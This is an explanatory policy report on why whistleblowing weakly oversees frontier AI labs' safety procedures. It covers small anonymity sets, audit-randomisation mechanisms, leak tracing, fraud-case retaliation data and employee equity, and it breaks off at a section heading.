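# Features of Frontier AI Labs That Weaken Whistleblowing as Oversight

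## What whistleblowing has to reveal about an AI company

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, work on scientific problems and operate computers for long stretches, and the same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. For the most part, the labs themselves decide which tests a model must pass, run the tests and report the results.

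They set out how they mean to do this in a safety framework, a published statement of the tests, thresholds and safeguards that a company will apply before it trains or releases a model. Typically, the company tests whether a model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the result crosses a stated threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first pilot began that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By May 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice now also require the developers they cover to assess and manage listed catastrophic risks, according to METR's comparison of the two.

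A safety-process lapse is a failure to carry out a safety procedure as promised, whether or not harm follows. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a company complies with its framework from whether the framework is adequate to the risk. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. A lapse concerns only compliance, so alleging one is a much narrower claim than alleging that the company is unsafe.

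Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who may be able to act on it. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with inside knowledge of the company's work. This definition closely follows one in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a white paper from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes as perhaps the most frequently used. Near and Miceli's definition covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices". The definition here also includes danger because much of what worries people at AI companies breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol, which may pose a clear risk and still violate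 no statute.

### Claims about outputs and claims about procedure

Suppose a company releases a model and makes two statements about it. The first is that the model will not give working instructions for making a nerve agent. The second is that a team of six spent four weeks before release running the full set of chemistry and biology tests on the final version, and no result crossed the threshold in the framework.

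Anyone with an account can test the statement about nerve agents. If one of several hundred phrasings produces the instructions, the statement is false, and other people can repeat the demonstration. Suppose, though, that the team actually had five days, tested a version three weeks older than the one the company released, and left out the one test that needed outside biologists. The released model is the same file and gives the same answers however the team tested it. A dangerous output found later by an outsider would not show that the team skipped a test, because careful testing misses things too, and the absence of such a finding would not show that the tests took place. The evidence that would settle the matter is in logs, calendars, messages and the memories of six people, all inside the company.

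This rule has exceptions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a case similar to the invented one. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, summarises the report in *Anonymous Sources*. According to that summary, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. METR, which had worked with OpenAI as an outside partner, corroborated the account. Few procedures have such an outside witness. The story also may not describe a lapse, since a shorter testing period breaks a promise only if the company had promised a longer one.

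Outsiders have the advantage in checking outputs only for models they can use. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can no more test claims about the outputs of those models than they can test claims about procedure.

Many people inside an AI company also cannot check what it does. Homewood and colleagues draw the line between the people who implement a framework and essentially everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees with limited visibility. A lab may employ thousands of people, almost none of whom could say whether a particular evaluation took place. Published documents are of limited help. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index on which major developers scored on average 47% for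 disclosure about risks and 31% for disclosure about the measures they take against them. Such scores count what a company discloses, so they do not show whether staff did what the disclosure describes.

### From noticing to correction

For whistleblowing to work as oversight of procedure, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices that a step did not happen, or did not happen as described.
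2. That person recognises it as a lapse, and not as a permitted exception or a change of plan.
3. The person decides to report it.
4. The report reaches a body able to act.
5. That body believes it.
6. The company corrects the fault, or the prospect of exposure deters it and its competitors from repeating it.

The list expands an older scheme by Near and Miceli, who described whistleblowing as four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and then whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. They thought that people are more likely to judge an activity wrongful when it conflicts with the organisation's own stated standards and when the evidence is unambiguous. A published safety framework provides such standards but does little to make the evidence unambiguous.

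A report can fail at any of these six steps. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had (an invented figure, and probably a generous one for some steps), all six would succeed about 26% of the time. The steps also affect one another, because people deciding whether to act consider whether later steps will succeed. In a survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents named the prospect that reporting would do some good as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation (dismissal, demotion, legal action or other harm in return for a report). Among Canadian public servants who had kept quiet about bad behaviour at work, 54% said they did so because they thought speaking up would make no difference and 45% because they feared reprisal, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity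 Commissioner. An engineer who expects not to be believed at the fifth step may therefore stop at the third. Expectations also affect deterrence, since managers who think a report is unlikely have little reason to fear one.

Six features of frontier AI labs weaken different links in the chain from recognising a lapse to correcting it. Often only a few people know whether a given test took place, so the employer can guess who spoke, which can discourage reporting. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that colleagues pass on by working together but have not written down, which makes a lapse harder to recognise and harder to explain to a stranger who must decide whether to believe the report. Employees hold large amounts of equity (shares, options or similar stakes received as pay), and fear of losing it or lowering its value can also discourage them from reporting. Loyalty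 to a mission can lead staff to see a skipped step as a reasonable sacrifice rather than a lapse, or to keep quiet about a lapse they do recognise for the good of the cause. Trade secrecy and security rules restrict each piece of information to the staff who need it (compartmentalisation), which stops people from noticing lapses in other teams' work, and impose duties of confidentiality that hinder reports to outside bodies able to act. Finally, it is difficult to prove that a step was skipped, which makes a report harder to believe and the lapse less likely to be corrected.

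Some of these features exist in other industries too, but are stronger in AI. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) singles out equity-heavy pay and the lack of laws to violate as points where existing statutes fit frontier AI badly. A small pool of witnesses may also encourage reporting. The Canadian white paper draws on research showing that bystanders feel less responsible the more other people are present, and the only witness to a skipped test cannot assume that a colleague will deal with it. It is hard to say in general whether that pressure outweighs the fear of being the obvious suspect. That fear has some basis. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 sent a message to remaining staff because almost nobody could prove it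 was retaliation.

### Four audiences for a report

A report inside the company goes to a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. The people who receive it can open the logs the same day and delay a release, which no outsider can do as quickly. They may also be the people who approved the shortcut being reported. According to AIWI's review, OpenAI's internal reporting policy lists violations of its safety framework as a category of concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Microsoft's framework allows staff to raise concerns about how the company implements it, with an option for anonymity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI reports that a revised policy gave the compliance team the central role, and considers the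 problem partly solved.

A regulator has no stake in the release date and may be able to demand records or impose a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, a person can lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority. But regulators tend to lack the knowledge to interpret a complaint. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think it unrealistic to expect government agencies to keep pace with AI development, and expect that often only the people who helped create a model will be able to identify its risks. If they are right, a whistleblower has to explain the concern within the report, which is difficult when it rests on tacit knowledge.

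Private outside groups, such as research organisations, watchdogs and advice services, cannot compel a company to hand anything over, though some have the technical understanding that an agency lacks. AIWI's Third Opinion service is for employees who are unsure whether what they see is cause for concern and do not want to disclose confidential information. It helps with recognition, the second link, but does not by itself put the facts before anyone who can act on them.

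The press cannot compel anything either, but it can make a problem harder to ignore. After Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that permitted chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, Meta revised the policy, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a Senate investigation opened. The story relied on that document, which Meta confirmed was real, but there would be no such document if the problem were a test that nobody ran. Employees who talk to reporters also risk being identified. AIWI describes how OpenAI's security staff fed news articles into a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and files, to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

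Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposed in Congress would cover reports to officials and within the company but, as Bullock and Arnold note, not reports to the media or watchdog groups.

Insiders often report to more than one audience. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers in its sample first reported inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. In AIWI's small set of named cases from technology companies, whistleblowers also went outside after internal channels failed. If a company handles the first report badly, the next one may therefore go to an audience that is less convenient for the company.

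### A specific lapse and a general warning

Much of what the public hears from AI insiders is general warnings or criticism rather than reports of a specific lapse. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company had "thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). In November more than two dozen sources told Mills that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to release safely.

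These are general warnings about where the technology or a company is heading, and they can matter a great deal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the Anthropic resignation went viral and that the company's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The order of events suggests that the resignation had some influence, but does not prove it. However, a general warning gives an investigator little help in checking whether a company followed its procedures. When Mills asked the companies for comment, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements and Anthropic to a delay it had accepted for the sake of security. Neither had to say whether a particular test had taken place, because no one had accused them of skipping one.

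A report of a specific lapse names the model, the step that went wrong, the promise it broke and the approximate date. Anyone with access to the records can then check the report, and the company has to answer it or visibly decline to. The same detail can help the company identify who supplied it, because few people would have known it. Perhaps six employees could have reported that the biology evaluation ran on the wrong version of the model, while thousands could have said that AI is moving too fast.

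### Why the evidence comes mostly from elsewhere

There is almost no direct evidence of how often insiders at frontier AI labs see lapses, or of what they do next. The frameworks date only from 2023. Companies hold any records of internal reports, and in an open letter, *Call on AI companies*, campaigners were still asking them to publish their reporting policies. AIWI has published 22 cases, six with named insiders and sixteen anonymous, but it did not ask the companies to corroborate any of them. The named cases include complaints about Tesla's driver-assistance software and Facebook's algorithms. AIWI has also been surveying employees at six AI companies and plans to publish a report.

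The features therefore have to be studied largely by other means. Formal models can show how anonymity works when few people know a fact, given assumptions about what the employer believes. Fraud records document actual retaliation and rewards, mostly in finance and other long-regulated industries. Experiments and surveys can isolate the effect of loyalty, but they ask people about situations in which they may have little at stake. Contracts, company policies and statutes establish what an insider may disclose, but not whether anyone would dare to disclose it. Research on other technical organisations is relevant to unwritten knowledge. The recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are the most directly relevant evidence, but there are few of them.

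Beri and Baker drew their thirty cases from lists of notable whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the sample contains only people who reported successfully, and that cases in which a report failed or nobody spoke often never become public. Any set of past cases has this bias. The thirty cases also differ from a skipped safety test in ways that probably made reporting easier. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, typically for around three years, which leaves time to gather documents and find allies. When a team skips a test in the last week before a release, the episode is over by the time anyone has decided what to do about it.

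## Formal models of anonymity when few people know

When an engineer anonymously reports a skipped test, the employer can often work out which group of people the report came from. Security researchers call this group the anonymity set. It consists of everyone who, as far as the employer can tell, could have made the report. The set starts as the whole workforce and shrinks as the employer rules out people who could not have known what was reported. If a lab has 3,000 employees and six of them knew that the biology tests ran on the wrong version of a model, the set has six members, and the other 2,994 employees do not help hide the whistleblower.

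The employer's list of who knew can be wrong. If a seventh employee heard about the test over lunch without the company's knowledge and then made the report, suspicion would fall on the six. An employer may also believe that only two people knew when six did, which is worse for those two. The whistleblower usually cannot see the list and has to guess how long it is.

### Small sets in past cases

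Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Snitches Get Stitches*, looked for a safer technical way to leak documents to journalists and came to think that technology was a small part of the problem. In most of the cases they read, which were published by the British whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, the anonymity set was small, and "sometimes it was just one person". They contrast these cases with that of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and whose anonymity set was tens of thousands of technical staff. They give no count of set sizes, and a charity chooses which cases to publish, so the finding is qualitative. It is unsurprising, though, because misconduct in a hospital ward or a bank branch is usually visible only to the people who work there.

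Encryption does not enlarge a source's anonymity set, and a specialised tool can shrink it. If six people have access to a document and only one uses the messaging app Signal, a leak sent through Signal points to that person. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found that none of the newspaper guides for sources seemed to help readers work out how large their set was.

They also describe whistleblowing as a game. The whistleblower decides whether to leak, and a journalist believes the story with some known probability. The employer can pay to suppress the story, to identify the source, or both. The public may side with the employer, the journalist or neither, and a regulator may or may not be strong enough to protect the whistleblower. One solves the game by working backwards, first finding what the employer would do at the end and then whether leaking is worthwhile given that.

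The number of suspects is not a variable in this game, but it affects how much the employer must spend to find the source. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the whistleblower values a published story at +10, a published story followed by punishment at −50, and silence or a disbelieving journalist at 0, and that the public sides with the journalist. With 600 suspects, the employer may find the search too expensive, and leaking is worthwhile. With six, the search costs almost nothing, so the employer always searches, and the outcome depends on the regulator. If the regulator protects the whistleblower with probability z, a published story is worth 10z − 50(1 − z), which is positive only when z is above 5/6. The whistleblower therefore needs to be more than about 83% confident of protection from a regulator that, for AI, barely exists yet.

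An employer may be able to retaliate against a whistleblower without identifying them. In *Riposte*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and Mazières (2017) built a messaging system that splits each message among several servers, so that nobody can link a message to its sender unless too many of the servers collude. In a 32-hour trial it handled 2,895,216 messages, enough to hide each sender among almost three million. But they point out that if a whistleblower is anonymous only among ten people, the employer can retaliate against all ten. This "punish-them-all" attack requires no code-breaking, though it becomes impractical as the group approaches a million.

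An employee who used *Riposte* to report the biology test would be one of three million people who could have sent the message, but one of six who could have written it, so the lab would have only six suspects. Dismissing all six would hurt a lab that needed them for the next release, since people who can run these tests are hard to replace. The lab could instead dissolve the team, move its members to duller work or give all six a poor bonus, and any of these could pass for ordinary management. Five of the six would be punished for something they did not do, which gives a whistleblower who likes those colleagues another reason to keep quiet.

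### Unequal suspicion

Employers rarely suspect everyone equally. Suppose six people knew, and the employer thinks one of them, a known critic, is ten times as likely to report as each of the others. If the critic has a weight of 10 and the other five have a weight of 1 each, the weights add up to 15, and the critic's share of the suspicion is 10/15, or 67%. If 600 people knew, the weights would add up to 609 and the critic's share would be 1.6%. In general, if one person in a group of n seems k times as likely to report as each of the others, that person's share is k/(k + n − 1). When k is 10, the share is above one half only if fewer than eleven people knew.

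These figures describe what the employer believes, regardless of who made the report. The critic's presence protects the five quiet colleagues, each of whom carries 1/15 of the suspicion (6.7%) even if they made the report, compared with 17% if the employer had suspected all six equally. This seems bad for oversight, because people who worry openly about safety are probably also the most likely to recognise a lapse and care about it, and they are the most exposed when few people know.

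The factor of ten is invented, and nobody outside a company knows whom its security staff suspect, but a recent case shows why a critic might worry. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information, and all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. No public evidence establishes that their posts drew the company's attention to them, and its records may have been enough to identify them. But their colleagues cannot tell whether the posts mattered, and a researcher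 with a similar public profile could reasonably expect to be among the first suspected after another leak.

### Deliberate noise

In all of these examples, the employer knows that somebody made a report. A whistleblower has another kind of protection if the employer cannot be sure that anyone did, and it can work even when only one person knew.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a game with three players. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to act against misconduct by an agent, such as a manager, and relies on messages from a monitor, the potential whistleblower. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the monitor reported. The threat can then frighten the monitor into silence, so the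 agent never has to carry it out. A principal whose interventions depend too heavily on reports therefore stops receiving them.

The remedy is for the principal to tie intervention less closely to reports, sometimes intervening without one and sometimes holding back after one. Suppose the regulator investigates 70% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one (invented figures again). If the manager punishes the monitor after every investigation, reporting raises the monitor's risk of punishment from 30% to 70%, instead of from zero to 100% as under the fully responsive policy. The threat also becomes a greater burden on the manager, who must sometimes carry it out against a monitor who obeyed. The drawback is that the regulator ignores some true reports and investigates some people about whom nobody complained.

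Someone other than the frightened respondent has to add the noise that hides who complained. In the survey method called randomised response, a respondent privately tosses a coin and must answer "yes" if it lands heads, so a "yes" doesn't reveal the true answer. But a respondent who is afraid to give any "yes" can ignore the coin and answer "no". Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, therefore predict that randomised response will do no better than a direct question. They expect better results from "hard garbling", in which the survey system records some answers as complaints whatever the respondent entered.

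González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to a summary on the research site VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors and randomly assigned the survey method. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised those rates by 290% and 271%, to roughly 6% and 7%. It also raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%.

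Removing the identifiers that tied answers to a worker's team did not increase reporting, even though it enlarged the anonymity set, the group of workers who could have given a particular answer. Making each complaint deniable had a larger effect in this factory. The result may not carry over to an AI lab. A harassment survey asks for one yes-or-no answer, which a computer can overwrite, and the firm can learn how common harassment is without acting on any single complaint. But an allegation about a skipped test consists of details, which a computer cannot plausibly invent for employees who reported nothing.

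### What an auditor's choices reveal

A regulator or external auditor can expose a whistleblower by auditing the company, even if it keeps the reports secret. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, analyse this problem with AI companies in mind. In their model, an auditor collects confidential reports about several targets, which may be companies, teams or safety processes, and chooses one target to audit in each round. The company under audit never sees the reports but sees the whole sequence of audits. It knows how the auditor chooses and is assumed to know everything about the reports except whether one particular report exists. Real companies know less, so a method that protects the whistleblower from this company should also work against real ones.

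The privacy guarantee compares two histories that are identical except that an employee files a report in the first and stays silent in the second. The company sees the audits and uses some rule to decide which history it is in. The rule's hit rate is how often it concludes there was a report when there was one, and its false-alarm rate is how often it concludes this when there was none. The guarantee is that, for every possible rule, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2, a rule that raises a false alarm 10% of the time can catch a real report at most 30% of the time.

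From this Richter and Kusner derive a limit on how much watching the audits can improve the company's guess. Let π be the company's initial belief that the report exists, and suppose π is at most one half. Without the audits, the company's best guess is "no report", which is right with probability 1 − π. A rule with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F is right with probability πH + (1 − π)(1 − F), an improvement of πH − (1 − π)F. Because 1 − π is at least as large as π, this improvement is at most π(H − F), and so at most πδ. When π is above one half, the same argument gives a limit of (1 − π)δ. The limit is highest when π is one half, where it equals δ/2. With δ at 0.2, a company that starts at fifty-fifty can be right at most 60% of the time, and one that starts out 90% sure that nobody reported can be right at most 92% of the time.

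An auditor that always goes to the most-reported target can guarantee little anonymity. With five targets and no reports, it picks at random, so each target has a 20% chance of being chosen. A single report raises the reported target's chance to 100%. That is an increase of 80 percentage points, so δ cannot be below 0.8.

The obvious fix is a form of randomised response in which the auditor randomises. With probability p it ignores the reports and picks a target at random, and otherwise it picks the most-reported one. A target with the only report is then chosen with probability (1 − p) + p/5, compared with 1/5 if there were no report. The difference is 0.8(1 − p). For δ to be 0.2, this difference can be at most 0.2, so p must be at least 0.75. A random choice misses the most-reported target four times out of five, so the auditor misses it at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, compared with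 80% if it always chose at random. The same calculation for stricter guarantees gives the following.

| δ | Company's best accuracy from a fifty-fifty start | Minimum share of random choices | Minimum rate of missing the most-reported of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 93.75% | 75% |

Richter and Kusner prove that, in general, randomised response can never beat random auditing by more than δ. The figures in the last column are also best cases. The setting they prove safe over any number of rounds is even more random, and with five targets and δ at 0.2, an auditor using it misses about 77% of the time.

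Even so, a visit from the auditor is evidence that someone reported. At p = 0.75, a lab has a 40% chance of an audit if it is the subject of the only report and a 20% chance if nobody reported. A lab that put the chance of a report at 50% should raise it to two thirds when the auditor arrives. The 60% limit still holds, because it averages over the occasions when no auditor comes. Of the six people who knew, the critic carries 67% of the suspicion. Assuming at most one of them reported, the lab's belief that the critic did so rises from 33% before the visit to 44% after it. The noise helps the critic, since the figure would be 56% if the auditor had always followed the reports, but the critic remains the main suspect.

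### A better mechanism that needs more reports

Randomised response wastes evidence, because the auditor tosses the same coin whether a target has one report or a hundred. Richter and Kusner instead propose that the auditor keep a running count of reports for each target, add random noise to every count and audit the target with the highest noisy total. After an audit, the auditor restarts that target's count with fresh noise. A single report changes one count by one, which the noise hides, but fifty reports about the same target stand out.

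The amount of noise depends mostly on δ. For 100 rounds of auditing, the basic noise term has a standard deviation of 3.1 reports when δ is 0.2 and 12.7 when δ is 0.05. Over 1,000 rounds, these rise only to 3.6 and 14.4, so an auditor can run the scheme for a long time with little extra noise.

In Richter and Kusner's first simulation of the mechanism, one target had some number of reports and the rest had none. As that number grew, the counting mechanism's errors fell quickly, while randomised response hardly improved. Their second simulation ran for 1,000 rounds with 50 targets and δ at 0.1. One target received an average of one report per round and the others 0.2 each. The counting mechanism performed similarly to an auditor that simply followed the reports, and randomised response did much worse. The comparison somewhat disadvantages randomised response, which ran at a very cautious setting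 that made almost every choice random, but by the general result no other setting could have improved it much.

AI labs would produce too few reports for these mechanisms to work well. The second simulation generates about eleven reports per round, or nearly 11,000 in total, while a skipped test that six people knew about might produce one. Under any mechanism that meets the guarantee, one report can raise a target's chance of an audit by at most δ, since a larger rise would reveal the report. The counting mechanism may raise it by less. If there are five targets, δ is 0.2, and the auditor has not visited one of them for 100 rounds, the noise accumulated on that target's count has a standard deviation of about five reports. If that target has the only report, the auditor misses it about 75% of the time, barely better than chance. If all six people report, the auditor still misses it about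 44% of the time.

Repeated reports by one person do not solve this, because the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of reports. A whistleblower who files three reports under a δ of 0.2 has a weaker guarantee, with a δ of 0.6. The scheme also requires an auditor that employees trust with the raw reports, and Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits to test it on.

For frontier AI, a simpler option may be to inspect every lab on a fixed schedule. If an auditor responsible for five labs did this, none of them could tell from an inspection whether anyone had reported. A report could still influence what the auditor looks at, provided that the company cannot infer the report from the auditor's questions. This would cost more than auditing on suspicion, but there are few enough frontier labs to make it feasible.

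### Team sizes and leak tracing at AI labs

How well these formal models describe a real lab depends heavily on how many people know about a given test. There is little public evidence of how many people work on particular evaluations, so the six in the example is an assumption. As a rough check, the eight sources for the *Financial Times* story about shortened testing at OpenAI were all familiar with the testing, so at least eight people knew the general pattern. Fewer may have known which test ran on which version of a model.

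There is better evidence on how a company might narrow the list. OpenAI's security staff reportedly trace leaks with a custom version of ChatGPT that produces something close to an anonymity set. Palazzolo's *Source*, the original report on the tool, describes it as cross-referencing articles with access logs. If 600 people could have opened a file and the logs show that nine did, the set shrinks to nine in a few minutes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the account rests on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

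A tool of this kind works best on leaked documents. It can match an article to a memo that the article paraphrases, but a skipped test may have left no memo. People who learned of the lapse in conversation will not appear in any log, and some who had access to the relevant channel will never have read it. In such a case the company might instead ask who was on the team, which takes no software and gives a short list if the team is small.

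One could object, with some reason, that employees at AI labs talk to each other and much of the staff knows what is going on, so the real sets are far larger than six. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting that April. The public learned of it more than a year later from two people who spoke anonymously, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Anyone who attended the meeting, or heard about it from someone who had, could have been one of those two sources. In a set that large, the calculated probability that any one person was a source is low, even for a known critic.

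But management had chosen to share the news of that breach with everyone. It has no reason to call a meeting about a skipped test, and labs that restrict information to the staff who need it will have less open discussion of this kind. Knowledge also tends to lose detail as it spreads. Six people know that the final model never went through the biology tests, thirty may have heard that the testing was rushed, and several hundred may sense that the release was hurried. A member of the largest group can speak fairly safely, but has only a rumour to pass on. Waiting for the story to spread enlarges the set, but the company may have released the model by then.

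### Reports that only a few people could have written

Every method so far hides either who sent a message or whether a message exists, but none keeps the sender anonymous once the employer reads a report containing information only a few people could know. Richter and Kusner state that their guarantee does not cover leaks from access logs, audits with too narrow a scope, or retaliation based on other information.

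Suppose a report states that the final version of the model failed to load on a Tuesday evening, and that the team lead decided on a call to reuse the previous version's results. Six people knew that the test had not run properly, but perhaps only three were on the call. If the report also quotes a message that the lead sent to one person, that person is the only possible source apart from the lead. Each detail makes the report easier to check but reduces the set of possible sources. An internal hotline offers little protection, because the investigator will normally have to read the details and may work near the people described in them.

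An outside recipient can do somewhat better by keeping the details to itself. Instead of asking about the Tuesday call, an auditor that knows about it can request the complete records of every evaluation for the last three releases and look for the gap where the whistleblower said it would be. The company then sees a broad request that any of several hundred employees, or none of them, might have prompted. This works only if the auditor has the right to make such requests and makes them often enough, at every lab, that one more attracts no attention. When the auditor asks the company to explain the missing test, it must also be able to say that it found the gap in the records.

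## Fraud records on retaliation, rewards and employee shares

The formal models take an employer's punishment of suspected whistleblowers as an input. Researchers who study corporate fraud have counted how often employers punished whistleblowers, and have tried to measure whether money made employees more or less willing to speak up. Almost all of their cases come from outside AI, and many concern large American companies whose shareholders sued them.

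### Who exposed fraud and what happened to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with some that did not concern the company's own managers. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the problem to light. They applied this test strictly, crediting the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the Enron whistleblower.

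In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's managers or board revealed the problem. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist who then got the credit.

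Employees were the whistleblowers in 27 cases before an adjustment for hidden short selling. They concealed their identity in 37% of these cases (the paper's introduction gives 45%). Of those who gave their names, 82%, or about 14 of 17, said that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many of them told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

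The 82% comes from the allegations of employees whose names became public, so it does not measure the risk that a typical whistleblower faces. In 29% of the named cases, the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired these people for complaining internally or whether they went public in revenge for being fired. But people who expected the harshest treatment probably kept quiet, so what happened to those who spoke may understate what the others would have faced had they reported.

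Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their thirty cases, which came from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. The range reflects cases in which they could not establish what happened. Employers unjustly fired 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and 27–37% were harassed. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. The overall retaliation rate is lower than the 82%, but still more than half.

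Only four of the thirty whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, and two later lost it. The 13% figure probably understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute it partly to their reliance on well-known cases, since a named person makes a better news story. They also suspect that stress led some people to overlook the option. The 37% in the fraud sample is probably a better guide, though that sample leaves out anyone whose report never led to a lawsuit.

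At least 87% of the thirty whistleblowers appeared to act at least partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also held a grudge. Because whistleblowers have reason to describe their own motives generously, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before assigning motives. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all 26 had filed suits that could pay them. Money may still have mattered most to colleagues who kept quiet.

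### What employees of AI labs have to lose

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, usually over several years. Employees who are dismissed normally forfeit the instalments still to come. OpenAI employees who left without signing its exit agreement could also have lost vested equity, until the company dropped those agreements in 2024. A scandal can also lower the price of the shares that a whistleblower keeps. Colleagues own the same shares, so a report can cost them money too, and they may be able to guess who made it.

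Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, but the typical employee probably has much less, since people who joined early received shares when they were cheap. Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million worth of shares at the offer price of $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

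OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. Employees of a private company can generally sell shares only when the company permits it, so a listing matters a great deal to them. A whistleblower's report that threatened to delay the listing would cost colleagues money just when they were most looking forward to it.

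A report's effect on the share price is hard to predict. In the fraud cases, prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure, though the median fall was smaller. A 20% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost its staff about $46 billion, or nearly $9 million each on average. But investors learn from an exposed fraud that past profits were false, whereas news of a skipped test doesn't change the accounts. That news might lower the price by 1%, or by too little to detect. The shares fell 27% without any whistleblower, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $81.91 five days later.

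Anthropic's employees also have some power over how the company is run. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which has no economic value but carries votes on certain limited matters. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees generally choose a majority of the board and by design have no financial interest in the company. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so people with a great deal of money in the company can help override the trustees.

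### Whether stock options buy silence

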